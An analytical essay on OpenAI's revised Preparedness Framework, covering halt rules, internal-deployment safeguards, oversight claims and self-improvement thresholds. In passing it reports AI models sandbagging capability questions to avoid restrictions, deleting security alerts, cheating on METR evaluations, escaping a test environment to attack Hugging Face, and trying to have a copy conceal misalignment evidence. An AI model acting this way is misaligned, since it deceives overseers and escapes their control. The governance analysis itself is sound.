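OpenAI didn't explain this change, but it did explain its general move towards cheaper, automated tests. It wrote that advances in reasoning can unlock new capabilities "without as much training as the previous paradigm", so models improve more often. That is a reasonable objection to counting processing power alone, but a weaker one to the beta, whose schedule already allowed for better algorithms.

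OpenAI now uses forecasts to decide whether to test a model in training and whether section 4.4 applies to it. But it dropped the beta's monthly report, in which the Preparedness team had to forecast changes in risk. Version 2 doesn't set a schedule for forecasts or assign them to anyone. The best evidence for a forecast would be tests on recent checkpoints, but OpenAI runs those only if a forecast indicates they are needed.

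OpenAI also reduced its testing of fine-tuned models. In *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, a report for Fortune, Goldman and Kahn (2025) quoted Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who objected that version 2 no longer required such tests. "OpenAI is quietly reducing its safety commitments," he wrote, though he was glad overall to see the framework updated. Under version 2, OpenAI would fine-tune a model in testing if it planned to release the weights. This condition makes sense for a product that customers reach only through OpenAI's servers, but it makes less sense for a development limit, since a thief or malicious employee with the weights could also fine-tune the model.

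A smaller deletion concerns pauses. In both versions, the SAG tries to recommend actions that are as targeted and non-disruptive as possible. In the beta, OpenAI also recognized that pausing deployment or development would be the last resort "(but potentially necessary)". It removed that acknowledgement in version 2.

A reader could not tell from OpenAI's change log that it had dropped the High-or-below rule, replaced it with a halt clause, and stopped tying tests to compute. The log's twelve items cover, among other things, the criteria for tracking a capability, the removal of the Low and Medium levels, the new reports, the lower priority of safety drills, and what OpenAI might do if a competitor released a dangerous model. The development limit is not among them. The closest item is the seventh, in which OpenAI promises more detail on how it expects "to safely develop and deploy" advanced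 models.

OpenAI's list of "key changes" omitted the replacement of the development limit. The list didn't claim to be complete, but the limit was one of only three safety baselines in the beta, so replacing it was surely a key change. The omission may have affected the coverage. Goldman and Kahn's article discusses persuasion and what OpenAI might now release at length, but doesn't mention limits on development.

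### Is the new rule stricter?

The rule's effect depends partly on where OpenAI set the Critical threshold, which it raised in some respects and lowered in others. In cybersecurity, OpenAI replaced "all software projects" with "many hardened real-world critical systems", roughly the kind of change Zvi had asked for.

In biology, by contrast, version 2 raised the Critical threshold. The beta rated a model Critical if it enabled anyone to create a known biological threat. Version 2 rates that ability High and reserves Critical for models that can help an expert create a highly dangerous new threat or carry out the whole process through connected equipment. OpenAI also removed persuasion, nuclear weapons and self-replication from the Tracked Categories, so they can no longer trigger a halt. The number of separate ways for a model to be Critical fell from nine in the beta to six in version 2.

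Within the categories that remain, version 2 was stricter than version 1 on the day OpenAI published it. OpenAI would have had to stop developing a Critical model, no mitigation could have changed the model's level, and there was no exception for safety work. The comparison changes once OpenAI writes a Critical standard. From then on, a forecast of Critical capability doesn't require OpenAI to stop training, fewer tests are mandatory, and how strict version 2 is depends on what the standard contains.

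Version 2 has no such standard. OpenAI's lists of possible safeguards and security practices are all for High capability. One forum commentator noted that OpenAI had yet to work out its response to Critical capabilities, and complained that the phrase "sufficiently minimize" would suit any level of danger. That is a particular problem here because High capability already requires safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk before deployment. If Critical requires the same thing, only earlier, it isn't clear what a separate Critical standard would add.

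Leaving the standard blank has some merit. In April 2025 OpenAI had no model that it considered even High, and a detailed plan for containing a Critical one would have been largely guesswork. As a placeholder, an order to stop is safer than a bad standard that staff could use to justify continuing. But the order is useful only if OpenAI will accept the losses from stopping once a model reaches Critical, and it made the promise at a time when it would have given up nothing by stopping.

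### The promise to update first

OpenAI intended to fill the gap before it had a model with Critical capability. It wrote in section 4.4 that it had no such models yet and expected "to further update this Preparedness Framework before reaching such a level". This expectation is slightly weaker than a commitment. OpenAI also promised to review the framework at least once a year and "potentially" update it.

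OpenAI's 2026 Frontier Governance Framework uses the Critical cybersecurity threshold, almost word for word, as its top tier for cyber risk, but it doesn't specify safeguards for that tier. On 18 August OpenAI said it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework", but it had not published one when it designated Astra Critical two weeks later.

The announcement of that decision comes closest to a Critical standard of anything OpenAI had published. For models as capable as Astra, OpenAI wrote, safeguards must "robustly prevent" malicious actors from using the model for serious attacks, and must quickly detect and contain harmful actions that the model takes by itself. These are goals, without the measurements and pass marks that version 2 requires when OpenAI assesses a safeguard. But OpenAI never said where it had to specify the standard or in how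 much detail, so a blog post might satisfy the halt clause if the clause is read literally.

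## What version 2 requires for internal use at High capability

OpenAI's halt clause applies only at Critical capability. At High, the company's staff may use a model every day while its development continues. What OpenAI must do before allowing this depends on whether version 2 covers the system and, if it does, which Tracked Category the system is High in.

### Which internal systems count

Version 2 applies to any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold, unless an existing Safeguards Report already deals with the risks. OpenAI gives examples, and three of them can fit a system that never leaves the company:

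- an agentic system that represents "a substantial increase in the capability frontier", including "significant agents deployed only internally"
- a significant change in how OpenAI deploys an existing model, if the earlier reports no longer fit
- an incremental update with an unexpectedly significant increase in capability

A model still in training counts only if OpenAI has selected one of its checkpoints for testing.

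None of the examples covers a new model that employees use, that answers questions but can't carry out tasks, and that OpenAI has no plans to release, because it is neither an agent nor an update to an older model. The general rule still seems to cover it, since giving employees a new model is a new deployment. The SAG makes the final decision in ambiguous cases.

Many cases could be ambiguous because OpenAI doesn't define "significant", "substantial" or "large-scale", a term it uses in the rule for internal deployment. An agent might be significant because of its skill, its number of users or the systems it can reach. It is also unclear whose capability frontier OpenAI means, and an agent that far outperforms the company's previous one may still trail a rival's.

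OpenAI narrows the scope further in a footnote. If it fine-tunes, compresses or distils a model that is below High (distilling means training a smaller model to imitate it), the resulting model will ordinarily need no extra safety measures unless there is reason to believe that its capability has risen significantly. Many specialised in-house models are probably made this way, and whether anyone tests them may depend on someone suspecting that they have improved.

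### The duties at High

| Tracked Category | Security controls | Safeguards against misuse | Safeguards against misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Yes | Before external deployment | None |
| Cybersecurity | Yes | For external deployment | For large-scale internal deployment |
| AI self-improvement | Yes | None | None |

Security controls are the only requirement that all three categories share, and OpenAI expects to have them in place while it develops the model. The company must limit access to people whose jobs require it, log and review that access, keep staff on call around the clock to respond to security alerts, and have outside auditors check the controls regularly.

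These controls mainly protect the model from theft, including by employees. Some would also restrict a misaligned model. For example, OpenAI says changes to critical infrastructure should need approval from more than one person, so an agent working through one engineer's account couldn't make them alone. But the agent could still do anything else the account allowed.

Only the cybersecurity row includes a duty concerning what a model might do by itself inside the company. This makes some sense, because hacking skills could help a model break out of a sandbox, whereas knowledge of biological viruses wouldn't. The lack of such a duty for self-improvement is harder to justify, since a model that does AI research may be working on the company's training code.

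OpenAI's general requirement for safeguards before it deploys a High model might apply where the cells are empty. But the biology row specifies external deployment, so OpenAI could reasonably say it meant to exclude internal use.

### Three systems that never leave the company

Suppose fifty OpenAI scientists use a model to help plan virology experiments, and the model has High capability in biology. OpenAI must secure the model against theft. It doesn't have to train the model to refuse dangerous requests or check what the scientists ask, because version 2 requires misuse safeguards only before external deployment. Access logs would show who used the model, but not necessarily what they used it for.

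The remaining danger is a malicious scientist. With only fifty known people that risk is fairly small, and OpenAI could make a formal case that it is. Among the claims OpenAI accepts as a defence against misuse is "trust-based access", meaning that the people with access won't use the model to cause severe harm. But version 2 doesn't require OpenAI to make this case for a model it keeps in-house.

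A coding agent that is High in cybersecurity needs both security controls and misalignment safeguards if the whole company uses it, because that deployment is clearly large-scale. Companies often introduce such tools gradually. If forty engineers tried the agent for two months first, OpenAI might decide that the trial wasn't large-scale, and the misalignment safeguards wouldn't be due until the wider rollout. But those engineers might include the people who run the company's servers, and each of them might run a hundred copies of the agent at once.

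"Large-scale" could refer to the number of users, the number of copies or the amount of computing power. None of these is a good measure of the damage a misaligned model could do, because a single copy with the right password might do serious harm. Scale is a better guide to how hard the model is to supervise, since forty engineers can perhaps read most of what their agents do but several thousand employees can't.

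A research agent that designs experiments and writes training code could be High in self-improvement but below High in cybersecurity. The table would then require OpenAI only to secure the agent against theft, even though a misaligned agent in that job could plant flaws in the next model. OpenAI treats High in self-improvement mainly as an early warning that AI research may be starting to accelerate.

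Such an agent would probably be High in cybersecurity as well. The first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity was below High in self-improvement, which suggests that models reach the High threshold sooner in cybersecurity. The misalignment safeguards would then apply to the research agent through the cybersecurity row, provided that it was deployed at large scale.

### Five ways to argue that a misaligned model is contained

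For a system like the company-wide coding agent, OpenAI must identify the plausible known ways a misaligned model could cause severe harm, then address each with at least one of five claims.

| Claim | What it means | Evidence OpenAI suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of autonomous capability | The model can't carry out the harm by itself | Tests of long-range autonomy |
| Value alignment | The model avoids harm in new situations without instructions, and shows very few signs of deception | Testers probe the model with adversarial requests and situations; past use shows no significant failures |
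| Instruction alignment | The model follows instructions, even vague ones, and those instructions rule out severe harm | Large-scale use or realistic tests, with no attempts to escape a container or lie to users |
| System oversight | People and other AI systems detect harmful actions and stop them | Testers play or train a hostile agent, and monitors catch a high proportion of its harmful behaviour; reviewers act on alerts in time |
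| System architecture | The model lacks the access or the persistence it would need | Testers attack the protections; the model tries to get past weaker versions of them |

OpenAI presents these as illustrations and says that many of the techniques need more research.

Some of the claims are much easier to defend than others. Companies use agents because they can work by themselves, so the claim that an agent can't will stop being true as agents improve. The claims of value alignment and instruction alignment both depend on the model behaving in real use as it does in tests, which is a shaky assumption. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that a 2026 OpenAI model sometimes deliberately underperformed on questions about its abilities. In some cases, its written reasoning was about "optimizing for survival" by avoiding restrictions on its deployment.

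System oversight and system architecture don't depend on the model behaving well. But architectural limits on access make an agent less useful, and employees will want a coding agent to reach the company's code and internal tools. A company-wide deployment would therefore have to rely mostly on oversight.

The forum commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomed the attention to misalignment but still called these directions "quite concerning/inadequate". OpenAI wants monitors to catch harmful behaviour at a "high recall rate", for example, but gives no number. The oversight test is demanding, though, because testers may train an agent to be as hostile as they like, and the monitors have to catch it. OpenAI would also need evidence that the people who receive the alerts understand them and act before significant harm occurs.

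### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding agent, on 5 February 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) calls it the first launch that the company treated as High in cybersecurity. The model passed the preset thresholds on all three of OpenAI's hacking tests. In one, the Cyber Range, models attack simulated networks from start to finish, and GPT-5.3-Codex solved 80% of the scenarios, against 53% for its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached High capability, but treated it as High because it couldn't rule that out.

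The card describes extensive safeguards against misuse by customers, including refusals, automated monitoring of conversations and identity checks. OpenAI had much less to report on misalignment. It had been monitoring its internal coding agents for five months, but asynchronously, so the monitors reviewed actions without delaying them. OpenAI conceded that this didn't prevent harm in a way that "would be adequate for a Safeguards Report for internal deployment risks".

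Five days later, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, had alleged that OpenAI triggered the High threshold in cybersecurity without putting the required misalignment safeguards in place. The allegation had legal weight because a California law now requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. The state attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

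OpenAI replied that the safeguards weren't required. It had already written in the card that it had "recently realized" that version 2 was ambiguous. It explained that it had meant to require misalignment safeguards only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction. A spokesperson told Nolan that GPT-5.3-Codex hadn't shown this ability in "proxy evaluations" and that internal experts, including the SAG, had confirmed the finding.

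The critics weren't persuaded. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me". The Midas Project argued that OpenAI couldn't prove the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It also argued that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

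### Which reading fits the text

In the cybersecurity row, the phrase OpenAI relied on is in the risk cell, where it introduces the warning about models that can get past sandboxes and monitoring. In the response cell, OpenAI requires misalignment safeguards "for large-scale internal deployment" and doesn't mention autonomy. So the condition OpenAI attached to this duty was about scale.

The five claims are even harder to reconcile with OpenAI's reading. One of the claims OpenAI can use to satisfy the duty for a High model is that the model lacks autonomous capability. If the duty arose only for models with long-range autonomy, OpenAI could never use that claim to satisfy it.

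OpenAI's reading would also make the cybersecurity rule nearly redundant. Version 2 already suggests, in another section, a misalignment safeguards report for any model that has long-range autonomy and is High in any Tracked Category. OpenAI could answer that this report is only a "potential response", and that the cybersecurity row makes it a firm requirement for models that are High in cybersecurity.

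The Midas Project has the better reading of the text. OpenAI's best argument is that safeguards exist to reduce the risk listed beside them, and the only misalignment risk in the High cybersecurity row depends on long-range autonomy, so the safeguards have nothing to prevent in a model that lacks it. This is a sensible policy, but it isn't what OpenAI wrote. In effect, OpenAI used the safety document for the first model the rule would have affected to amend the rule.

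It could have done so earlier. In November 2025, OpenAI wrote in the system card for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier coding agent, that it expected models to cross the High cybersecurity threshold "in the near future".

The two readings might have led to the same decision. Even if the duty applied, OpenAI could have used the model throughout the company by claiming that the model lacked autonomy. But it would have had to make that claim in a Safeguards Report, with a measure of autonomy and a threshold. It would have struggled to do this, because it admitted in the card that it had no robust evaluations or thresholds for long-range autonomy. It relied on proxies such as TerminalBench, a benchmark for AI agents.

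The evidence in the card is mixed. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation observed the model making progress on difficult hacking tasks after tens of hours of work. In a Cyber Range scenario, the model set off alerts, found a key that the test's designers had left exposed by mistake, and used it to delete the alerts. The scenario required the model to evade a network's defences, so this doesn't show misalignment, but it does show the model defeating a monitoring system. But Irregular, a security company, found that the model solved none of the challenges in a test of long, multi-stage attacks, and that it often gave up or asked for hints, against its instructions.

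This evidence neither establishes nor rules out long-range autonomy. OpenAI treated the model as High in hacking because it couldn't exclude the possibility, but it was less cautious about autonomy, where it treated a lack of proof as a reason to skip the safeguards. Apollo also noted that the model's skill at sabotaging AI research in simple test settings may reduce confidence in safety arguments that rest mainly on inability, and OpenAI's argument was one of those.

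### What changed after the summer

The dispute returned in July, after OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. The models had reportedly operated independently for days. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has…*, Nolan (2026) quoted Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, as saying that the model responsible "clearly has long-range autonomy, so where are the safeguards now".

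Johnston has a strong point about future use. If those models had long-range autonomy, OpenAI needed misalignment safeguards for any large-scale internal deployment of them, even under its own reading. The incident doesn't prove that OpenAI broke this rule, because the models escaped during an evaluation, and the cybersecurity row doesn't mention evaluations. This omission is a serious gap because a test of hacking skills is one of the more likely places for a model to attack something.

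In August, OpenAI acknowledged that its monitoring had concentrated on internal deployments of frontier models and on frontier RL runs, and hadn't covered every training run or every use of a model with tools. In the new system, detectors check a model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) and pass suspicious cases to other AI systems, which investigate. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it watches.

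OpenAI also replayed the records of the Hugging Face incident through the new system. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This is useful evidence for an oversight claim, but it is weaker than a test against a new hostile agent because OpenAI already knew what kind of attack the system would face.

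By November, OpenAI was monitoring all internal deployments that used tools, whether or not the model had shown long-range autonomy. This practice was broader than the rule it defended in February. An agent could still do a lot of damage before anyone paused it, so OpenAI would probably need to restrict access as well.

### What OpenAI must publish

OpenAI promises to release information about its test results "for major deployments", including the scope of testing, the capability evaluations in each Tracked Category and the reasons for the deployment decision. For a model above a High threshold, this also includes information about safeguards. OpenAI may redact or summarise any of this where necessary, for example to protect safety or intellectual property.

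"Major" is also undefined. Because OpenAI uses "deployment" for internal use too, giving a powerful agent to the whole company could count as a major deployment. But when OpenAI announced version 2, it promised to publish its findings "with each frontier model release", and every example it gave was a released system. An outsider would find it very hard to show that OpenAI had broken its commitment by publishing nothing about a system it used only internally.

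Employees have more rights here than the public. They can request a summary of the test results and of the SAG's recommendations, except where the information is highly sensitive, and can report suspected violations. California's law doesn't give outsiders similar access, because lawmakers removed risk assessments of internally used models from its public disclosure rules. A California State Assembly bill analysis says developers must instead give confidential summaries to a state office.

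Outsiders learned about OpenAI's February monitoring and its reading of the cybersecurity rule from the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI was selling. If OpenAI had kept the model for its own engineers, it probably wouldn't have had to publish a card, and the Midas Project would have had nothing to compare with the framework.

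## The self-improvement category and models kept inside OpenAI

Release matters less for self-improvement than for any other Tracked Category. In biology and cybersecurity, OpenAI mostly worries that a person or a model will attack someone. Self-improvement can become dangerous without an attack or a public release, because OpenAI's staff use each model to build the next one sooner.

OpenAI wrote in version 2 that a major acceleration could bring new capabilities and risks faster than its oversight practices could identify and mitigate them. One of those risks is that humans lose control of the AI system. If a thorough round of safety testing took six weeks and a new generation of models arrived every four, the results would always describe a model that staff had already replaced.

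### How the definitions changed

In the beta, OpenAI put AI research in a broader category called model autonomy, which also covered a model's ability to copy itself and escape from the company. A model was High if it could do open-ended, novel machine-learning tasks on a production codebase (the code for software a company runs) and those tasks were a significant step towards self-improvement. OpenAI's example was a pull request, meaning a proposed change to shared code, that trains a new model on highly diverse data to make it better at editing code. OpenAI thought a High model would speed up AI research immediately but couldn't yet sustain the improvements, and that limited computing power would hold it back.

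A model could reach the Critical level in three ways, one of which was doing AI research fully autonomously. The framework's example was a model that finds and validates a doubling of compute efficiency by itself, so that the same chips can do the training work of twice as many. Because OpenAI had promised new tests whenever effective compute more than doubled, two such discoveries in a row would have required a retest even if the company bought no new chips.

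Zvi thought both levels were too high. He described High as "very much on the edge of potential RSI" (recursive self-improvement, the cycle in which AI systems build better AI systems). He wanted to halt development at High, at least until research on controlling very capable AI was much further along.

In version 2, OpenAI moved long-range autonomy and self-replication to the Research Categories and made AI self-improvement its own Tracked Category. It explained that a rapid, hard-to-track acceleration in AI capabilities was a distinct risk that it tested for differently.

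| | The beta (2023) | Version 2 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| **High** | The model does open-ended, novel machine-learning tasks on a production codebase that are a significant step towards self-improvement | The model helps as much as a very good mid-career research engineer assisting each OpenAI researcher would, compared with 2024 |
| **Critical** (AI research only) | The model does AI research fully autonomously, for example by finding and validating a 2x gain in compute efficiency | The model is a superhuman research-scientist agent, or it produces a new generation in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and keeps that up for several months |

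The beta's High threshold described a task, so staff could test a model by giving it a suitable piece of the codebase. Version 2's threshold describes an effect on the whole research organisation, which depends on both the model and how researchers use it. A model that nobody has used yet has had no effect, so OpenAI must either predict the effect from tests or wait until staff have worked with the model for a while. Waiting would be awkward because OpenAI expects to have the security controls for a High model in place during development.

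It isn't obvious which High threshold is easier to reach. A model might complete the pull request but be too unreliable to help every researcher as much as an engineer would. Another might do badly at open-ended work but save researchers a lot of time on routine code.

The Critical threshold clearly became harder to reach in version 2. Under the beta, an AI system would have counted as Critical if it worked alone, was about as good as an ordinary researcher, and found one way to double efficiency. The same system would not be Critical under version 2, because it isn't superhuman and one discovery wouldn't make every generation arrive five times faster.

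Version 2 also removed most of the consequences of a High rating. Under the beta, OpenAI couldn't have released a model still rated High in autonomy after mitigation, which would have been a serious obstacle to selling a good coding agent. The only requirement OpenAI lists in version 2 for a model rated High in self-improvement is to secure it against theft.

### The arithmetic of a fivefold speed-up

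OpenAI calls the superhuman agent a leading indicator, which should appear early, and the faster generations a lagging indicator, which confirms an acceleration that has already happened. Its example of a generational improvement is the step from o1 to o3, two of its reasoning models. Its example of a fivefold speed-up is a generation that takes four weeks, which implies about 20 weeks per generation in 2024.

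OpenAI doesn't define "several months". If it means three months, or 13 weeks, the company would go through about three generations (13 ÷ 4 = 3.25) before a model met the lagging indicator. The same progress would have taken 65 weeks, or 15 months, at the 2024 pace. If it means six months, the total would be six and a half generations, or two and a half years of progress at the 2024 pace.

*OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a forum critique, puts the figure at roughly three years, taking "several" to mean six months. Six months at five times the speed would give slightly less, two and a half years. But the critique also makes the charitable assumption that research jumps straight from normal speed to fivefold. In practice, research would probably speed up gradually, and the months at two, three and four times the old speed would add to the total.

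The build-up might also stop short of five.

| Speed compared with 2024 | Weeks per generation | Generations per year | Does it meet the lagging indicator? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1x | 20 | 2.6 | No |
| 2x | 10 | 5.2 | No |
| 4x | 5 | 10.4 | No |
| 5x | 4 | 13 | Yes, after several months |

OpenAI could progress at four times the 2024 speed indefinitely without reaching Critical by this route. The critique contrasts this with Anthropic, which it says used a threshold of 2x.

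The wording is also odd because it refers to a single model causing months of acceleration. With a new generation every four weeks, staff would presumably switch to each new model, so they would have stopped using the one that started the speed-up by the time anyone could confirm it. The sensible response would be to treat the newest model as Critical, though OpenAI doesn't specify this.

The leading indicator therefore has to detect a dangerous research agent before those three generations go by, as well as an acceleration that settles at three or four times the old speed. It also has to cover the case in which AI systems do all the research and progress still isn't five times faster. This can happen because a 20-week generation can take four weeks only if everything that AI can't speed up fits into those four weeks. If the large training runs alone take six weeks, the speed-up can't exceed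 20 ÷ 6, or about 3.3, however good the automated researchers are.

This is a realistic possibility. In *Research acceleration* (2026), a September post on how its staff use AI, OpenAI predicted that the tasks hardest to automate would become the important bottlenecks and that computing power might also matter more over time.

OpenAI describes the leading indicator only as "a superhuman research-scientist agent" and names no test for it. OpenAI does not say whether the agent must beat the average researcher or the best one, or whether it must choose which problems to work on or only solve the ones people give it. Ten thousand copies of an agent slightly worse than a good human researcher could speed up research enormously, even if none of them were superhuman.

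The critique recommends more or less ignoring this indicator, because a warning that comes only once a model is better than the best humans at AI research comes too late to act on. The objection is fair if the SAG reads "superhuman" that way. But the idea behind the indicator is sound, since a very capable research agent should show up in tests before it has spent months speeding up the company's research. OpenAI could fix the indicator by naming the tests and setting the threshold somewhat below superhuman.

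### Measuring progress against 2024

The High threshold and the lagging indicator both require a comparison with 2024, and OpenAI may not have the data for one. It reported in September that experiments per active experimenter had reached an all-time high in August 2026, but it began tracking that number only in January 2025. Its computing power had also grown significantly since 2025, which can let people run more experiments with or without AI help.

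Even good records from 2024 wouldn't be enough to measure what the assistant adds, because OpenAI also needs to know how productive the same people would be today without it. It could ask some researchers to work without agents for a month, but many have built their habits around agents and would probably do worse than they did in 2024, so the experiment would exaggerate the benefit. Researchers hired since 2024 have no baseline from that year at OpenAI.

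A different problem with the lagging indicator is that OpenAI hasn't defined a generational improvement. It could measure one by perplexity, a score for how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reported on 30 November that OpenAI wanted the industry to use perplexity and other evaluations as a common benchmark.

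Perplexity would be a poor measure of progress in OpenAI's own example, o1 to o3, because both models were built around step-by-step reasoning. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, concedes that perplexity misses gains from such techniques, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report that draws on TechCrunch. He also concedes that scores are hard to compare between laboratories, and outsiders can't verify OpenAI's scores because they come from its internal code.

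The forum critique goes further and calls the lagging indicator unmeasurable. It cites the research group Epoch AI, whose estimate of how quickly pre-training becomes more efficient has a 95% range of 4.5 to 14.3 months. If the best-measured trend in the field is uncertain by a factor of three, a fivefold acceleration might be hard to distinguish from noise.

That seems overstated for the extreme case. A company that produced a leap as big as o1 to o3 every four weeks, several times in a row, would surely notice. The uncertainty matters much more at two or three times the 2024 speed, where staff could disagree in good faith about whether anything unusual was happening. It also matters at five times that speed if the high cost of a halt gives the people deciding a reason to doubt the numbers.

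### Where OpenAI's models stand

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) covers three models, Sol, Terra and Luna. OpenAI treated all three as High in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, but found that none reached High in self-improvement. It reached the same conclusion about new versions of Sol and Luna in its *GPT-5.6 August Updates*.

METR, a research organisation that tests how much AI models can do by themselves, evaluated Sol in June. It concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and didn't meet the Critical threshold for self-improvement (METR, 2026). It did not say whether Sol met the High threshold.

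METR did not base its conclusion on a direct measurement of Sol, because cheating made its main test unreliable. The test estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long skilled people need for the task. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested on the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR estimated a time horizon of about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success. Excluding the cheating attempts gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours.

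METR doesn't consider any of these numbers robust. It relied instead on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. These suggested that Sol wasn't far beyond other leading models. The conclusion that Sol is below Critical is probably right, since Critical describes a research organisation transformed by AI, but the evidence for it is indirect.

METR was also bound by a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the post. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. Still, the evaluation partly addresses a complaint in the forum critique, which noted that self-improvement was the only Tracked Category without an outside evaluator in the system card for GPT-5.5, an earlier model.

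The critique proposes that OpenAI replace the Critical threshold with a fixed line, and halt when an independent body finds that a model's time horizon has passed two months, or about 350 working hours. If Sol's horizon is 11 hours, it is about five doublings short of that line, or 17 months at the pace the critique assumes. If it is 270 hours, Sol has almost reached the line. A number is better than "several months", but the measured horizon currently depends on how the evaluator treats cheating.

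METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* includes a separate method for analysing how much AI automation is speeding up capability growth inside a developer. This is much closer to what OpenAI's thresholds cover.

On 6 September, OpenAI announced that by its own measurements it had an automated research intern, a goal it had set the previous autumn. OpenAI uses the term for a system that works under human direction and can do clearly specified research tasks, including some that would take a skilled person a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

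By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was getting 3.1 eight-hour workdays of agent effort for every human workday. Before June, agents had worked less in total than people did. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the 3.1 figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

The agents still need a lot of help. In the six months before the post, people intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. This figure excludes failures, so agents finished well under half of all such tasks alone. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge success and excluded uncertain cases. People still set the research priorities, and high-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents produced.

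Agents have taken over some work that used to need an experienced colleague. Several OpenAI teams held office hours to help researchers fix broken experiments. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team has stopped holding them.

OpenAI didn't explain in the post how the intern compares with the High threshold, although the post was the obvious place to do so. An intern is junior to a mid-career engineer, and a good mid-career engineer wouldn't need help with half of the half-day tasks they complete successfully. The announcement is therefore compatible with a finding below High. But the threshold is about impact, and a weaker assistant can make up for its mistakes by working overnight and in several copies at once. By August, the median researcher was using more than $600 of agent time a day at list prices, or about $150,000 over a working year, which is an engineer's salary in many places. OpenAI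 is probably at or close to High.

OpenAI admitted in the same post that it doesn't yet know how to safely reach full recursive self-improvement. Over the same holiday weekend, Pachocki published an essay on the growing dangers and called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily, according to *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* in Fortune (Kahn, 2026).

### Is security enough at High?

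OpenAI calls High a milestone on the way to Critical. The company will need large investments in safety research, operations and security by the time it reaches Critical, and it reasons that it won't be ready unless it has made significant progress on all three by High.

Given that purpose, requiring security first is defensible. A model that works like a good engineering assistant won't cause thousands of deaths just by being helpful, and training it to refuse AI research would defeat the point of having it. A thief, however, would get the same boost to AI research without OpenAI's oversight. The forum commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticizes much of version 2 but considers this High threshold "not too high", and its author isn't worried about self-improvement in models below it.

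The weakness is that OpenAI cites three kinds of investment to justify the milestone but requires only one. It doesn't have to show progress on safety research or on operations, such as having enough staff to supervise its agents. It could reach High, secure the model, and then reach Critical without progress on the other two. The halt clause would then be the main protection, and OpenAI could end the halt by writing a standard.

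The definition of High also assumes heavy internal use, since it describes every OpenAI researcher having a capable assistant. OpenAI attached no condition to that use. The same commentary tentatively suggests that internal deployment at this level should trigger safeguards against misalignment. That seems right, because a misaligned assistant could plant flaws in the next model.

Sol provides some evidence that the worry is real. OpenAI told METR about internal incidents in which the model tried to have another copy of itself conceal evidence of misalignment. METR was reassured that OpenAI's monitoring of internal use had uncovered relevant incidents, but said it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. Monitoring was therefore needed even at a capability level that OpenAI places below High, but the self-improvement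 category didn't require it.

In practice, the cybersecurity category will often fill this gap. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes an alignment evaluation that could block internal use of the model, followed by a period of restricted access before staff could use it widely as a coding agent. The critics want safeguards of this kind. But OpenAI explained that the framework required safeguards for internal deployment because of Astra's hacking ability and autonomy, so an equally good research agent that was worse at hacking might not have triggered them.

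## The research categories and autonomous internal agents

An agent that works alone for days can be dangerous even if it is a mediocre hacker. It might do badly on purpose in safety tests, plant flaws in the code that restrains it, or copy itself to a computer OpenAI doesn't control. In version 2, OpenAI put abilities like these into Research Categories, which it studies without setting thresholds. The halt clause applies only when a model crosses a threshold, so these abilities never trigger it by themselves.

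OpenAI promises to keep studying how each ability could cause harm, to develop better tests, and to publish summaries of its findings "where feasible". The SAG receives periodic reviews and can recommend changes to the company's practices or the framework. OpenAI also lists a "potential response" for each category, but that wording commits it to very little.

### Five criteria for a threshold

OpenAI sets thresholds for an ability only if the risk meets five criteria, which it based partly on a framework published by Meta:

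- Plausible: OpenAI can identify a chain of causes leading from the ability to severe harm.
- Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
- Severe: the harm could plausibly be large enough to meet the framework's definition of severe harm.
- Net new: people could not have brought about the same outcome, at the same scale and cost, with the tools of about 2021.
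- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to undo it.

According to OpenAI, some Research Categories need more work before anyone can measure them rigorously. Others do no direct harm but could weaken the safeguards against the tracked risks. For example, deliberately failing a hacking test harms nobody directly, but it may hide a model's Critical level of hacking ability.

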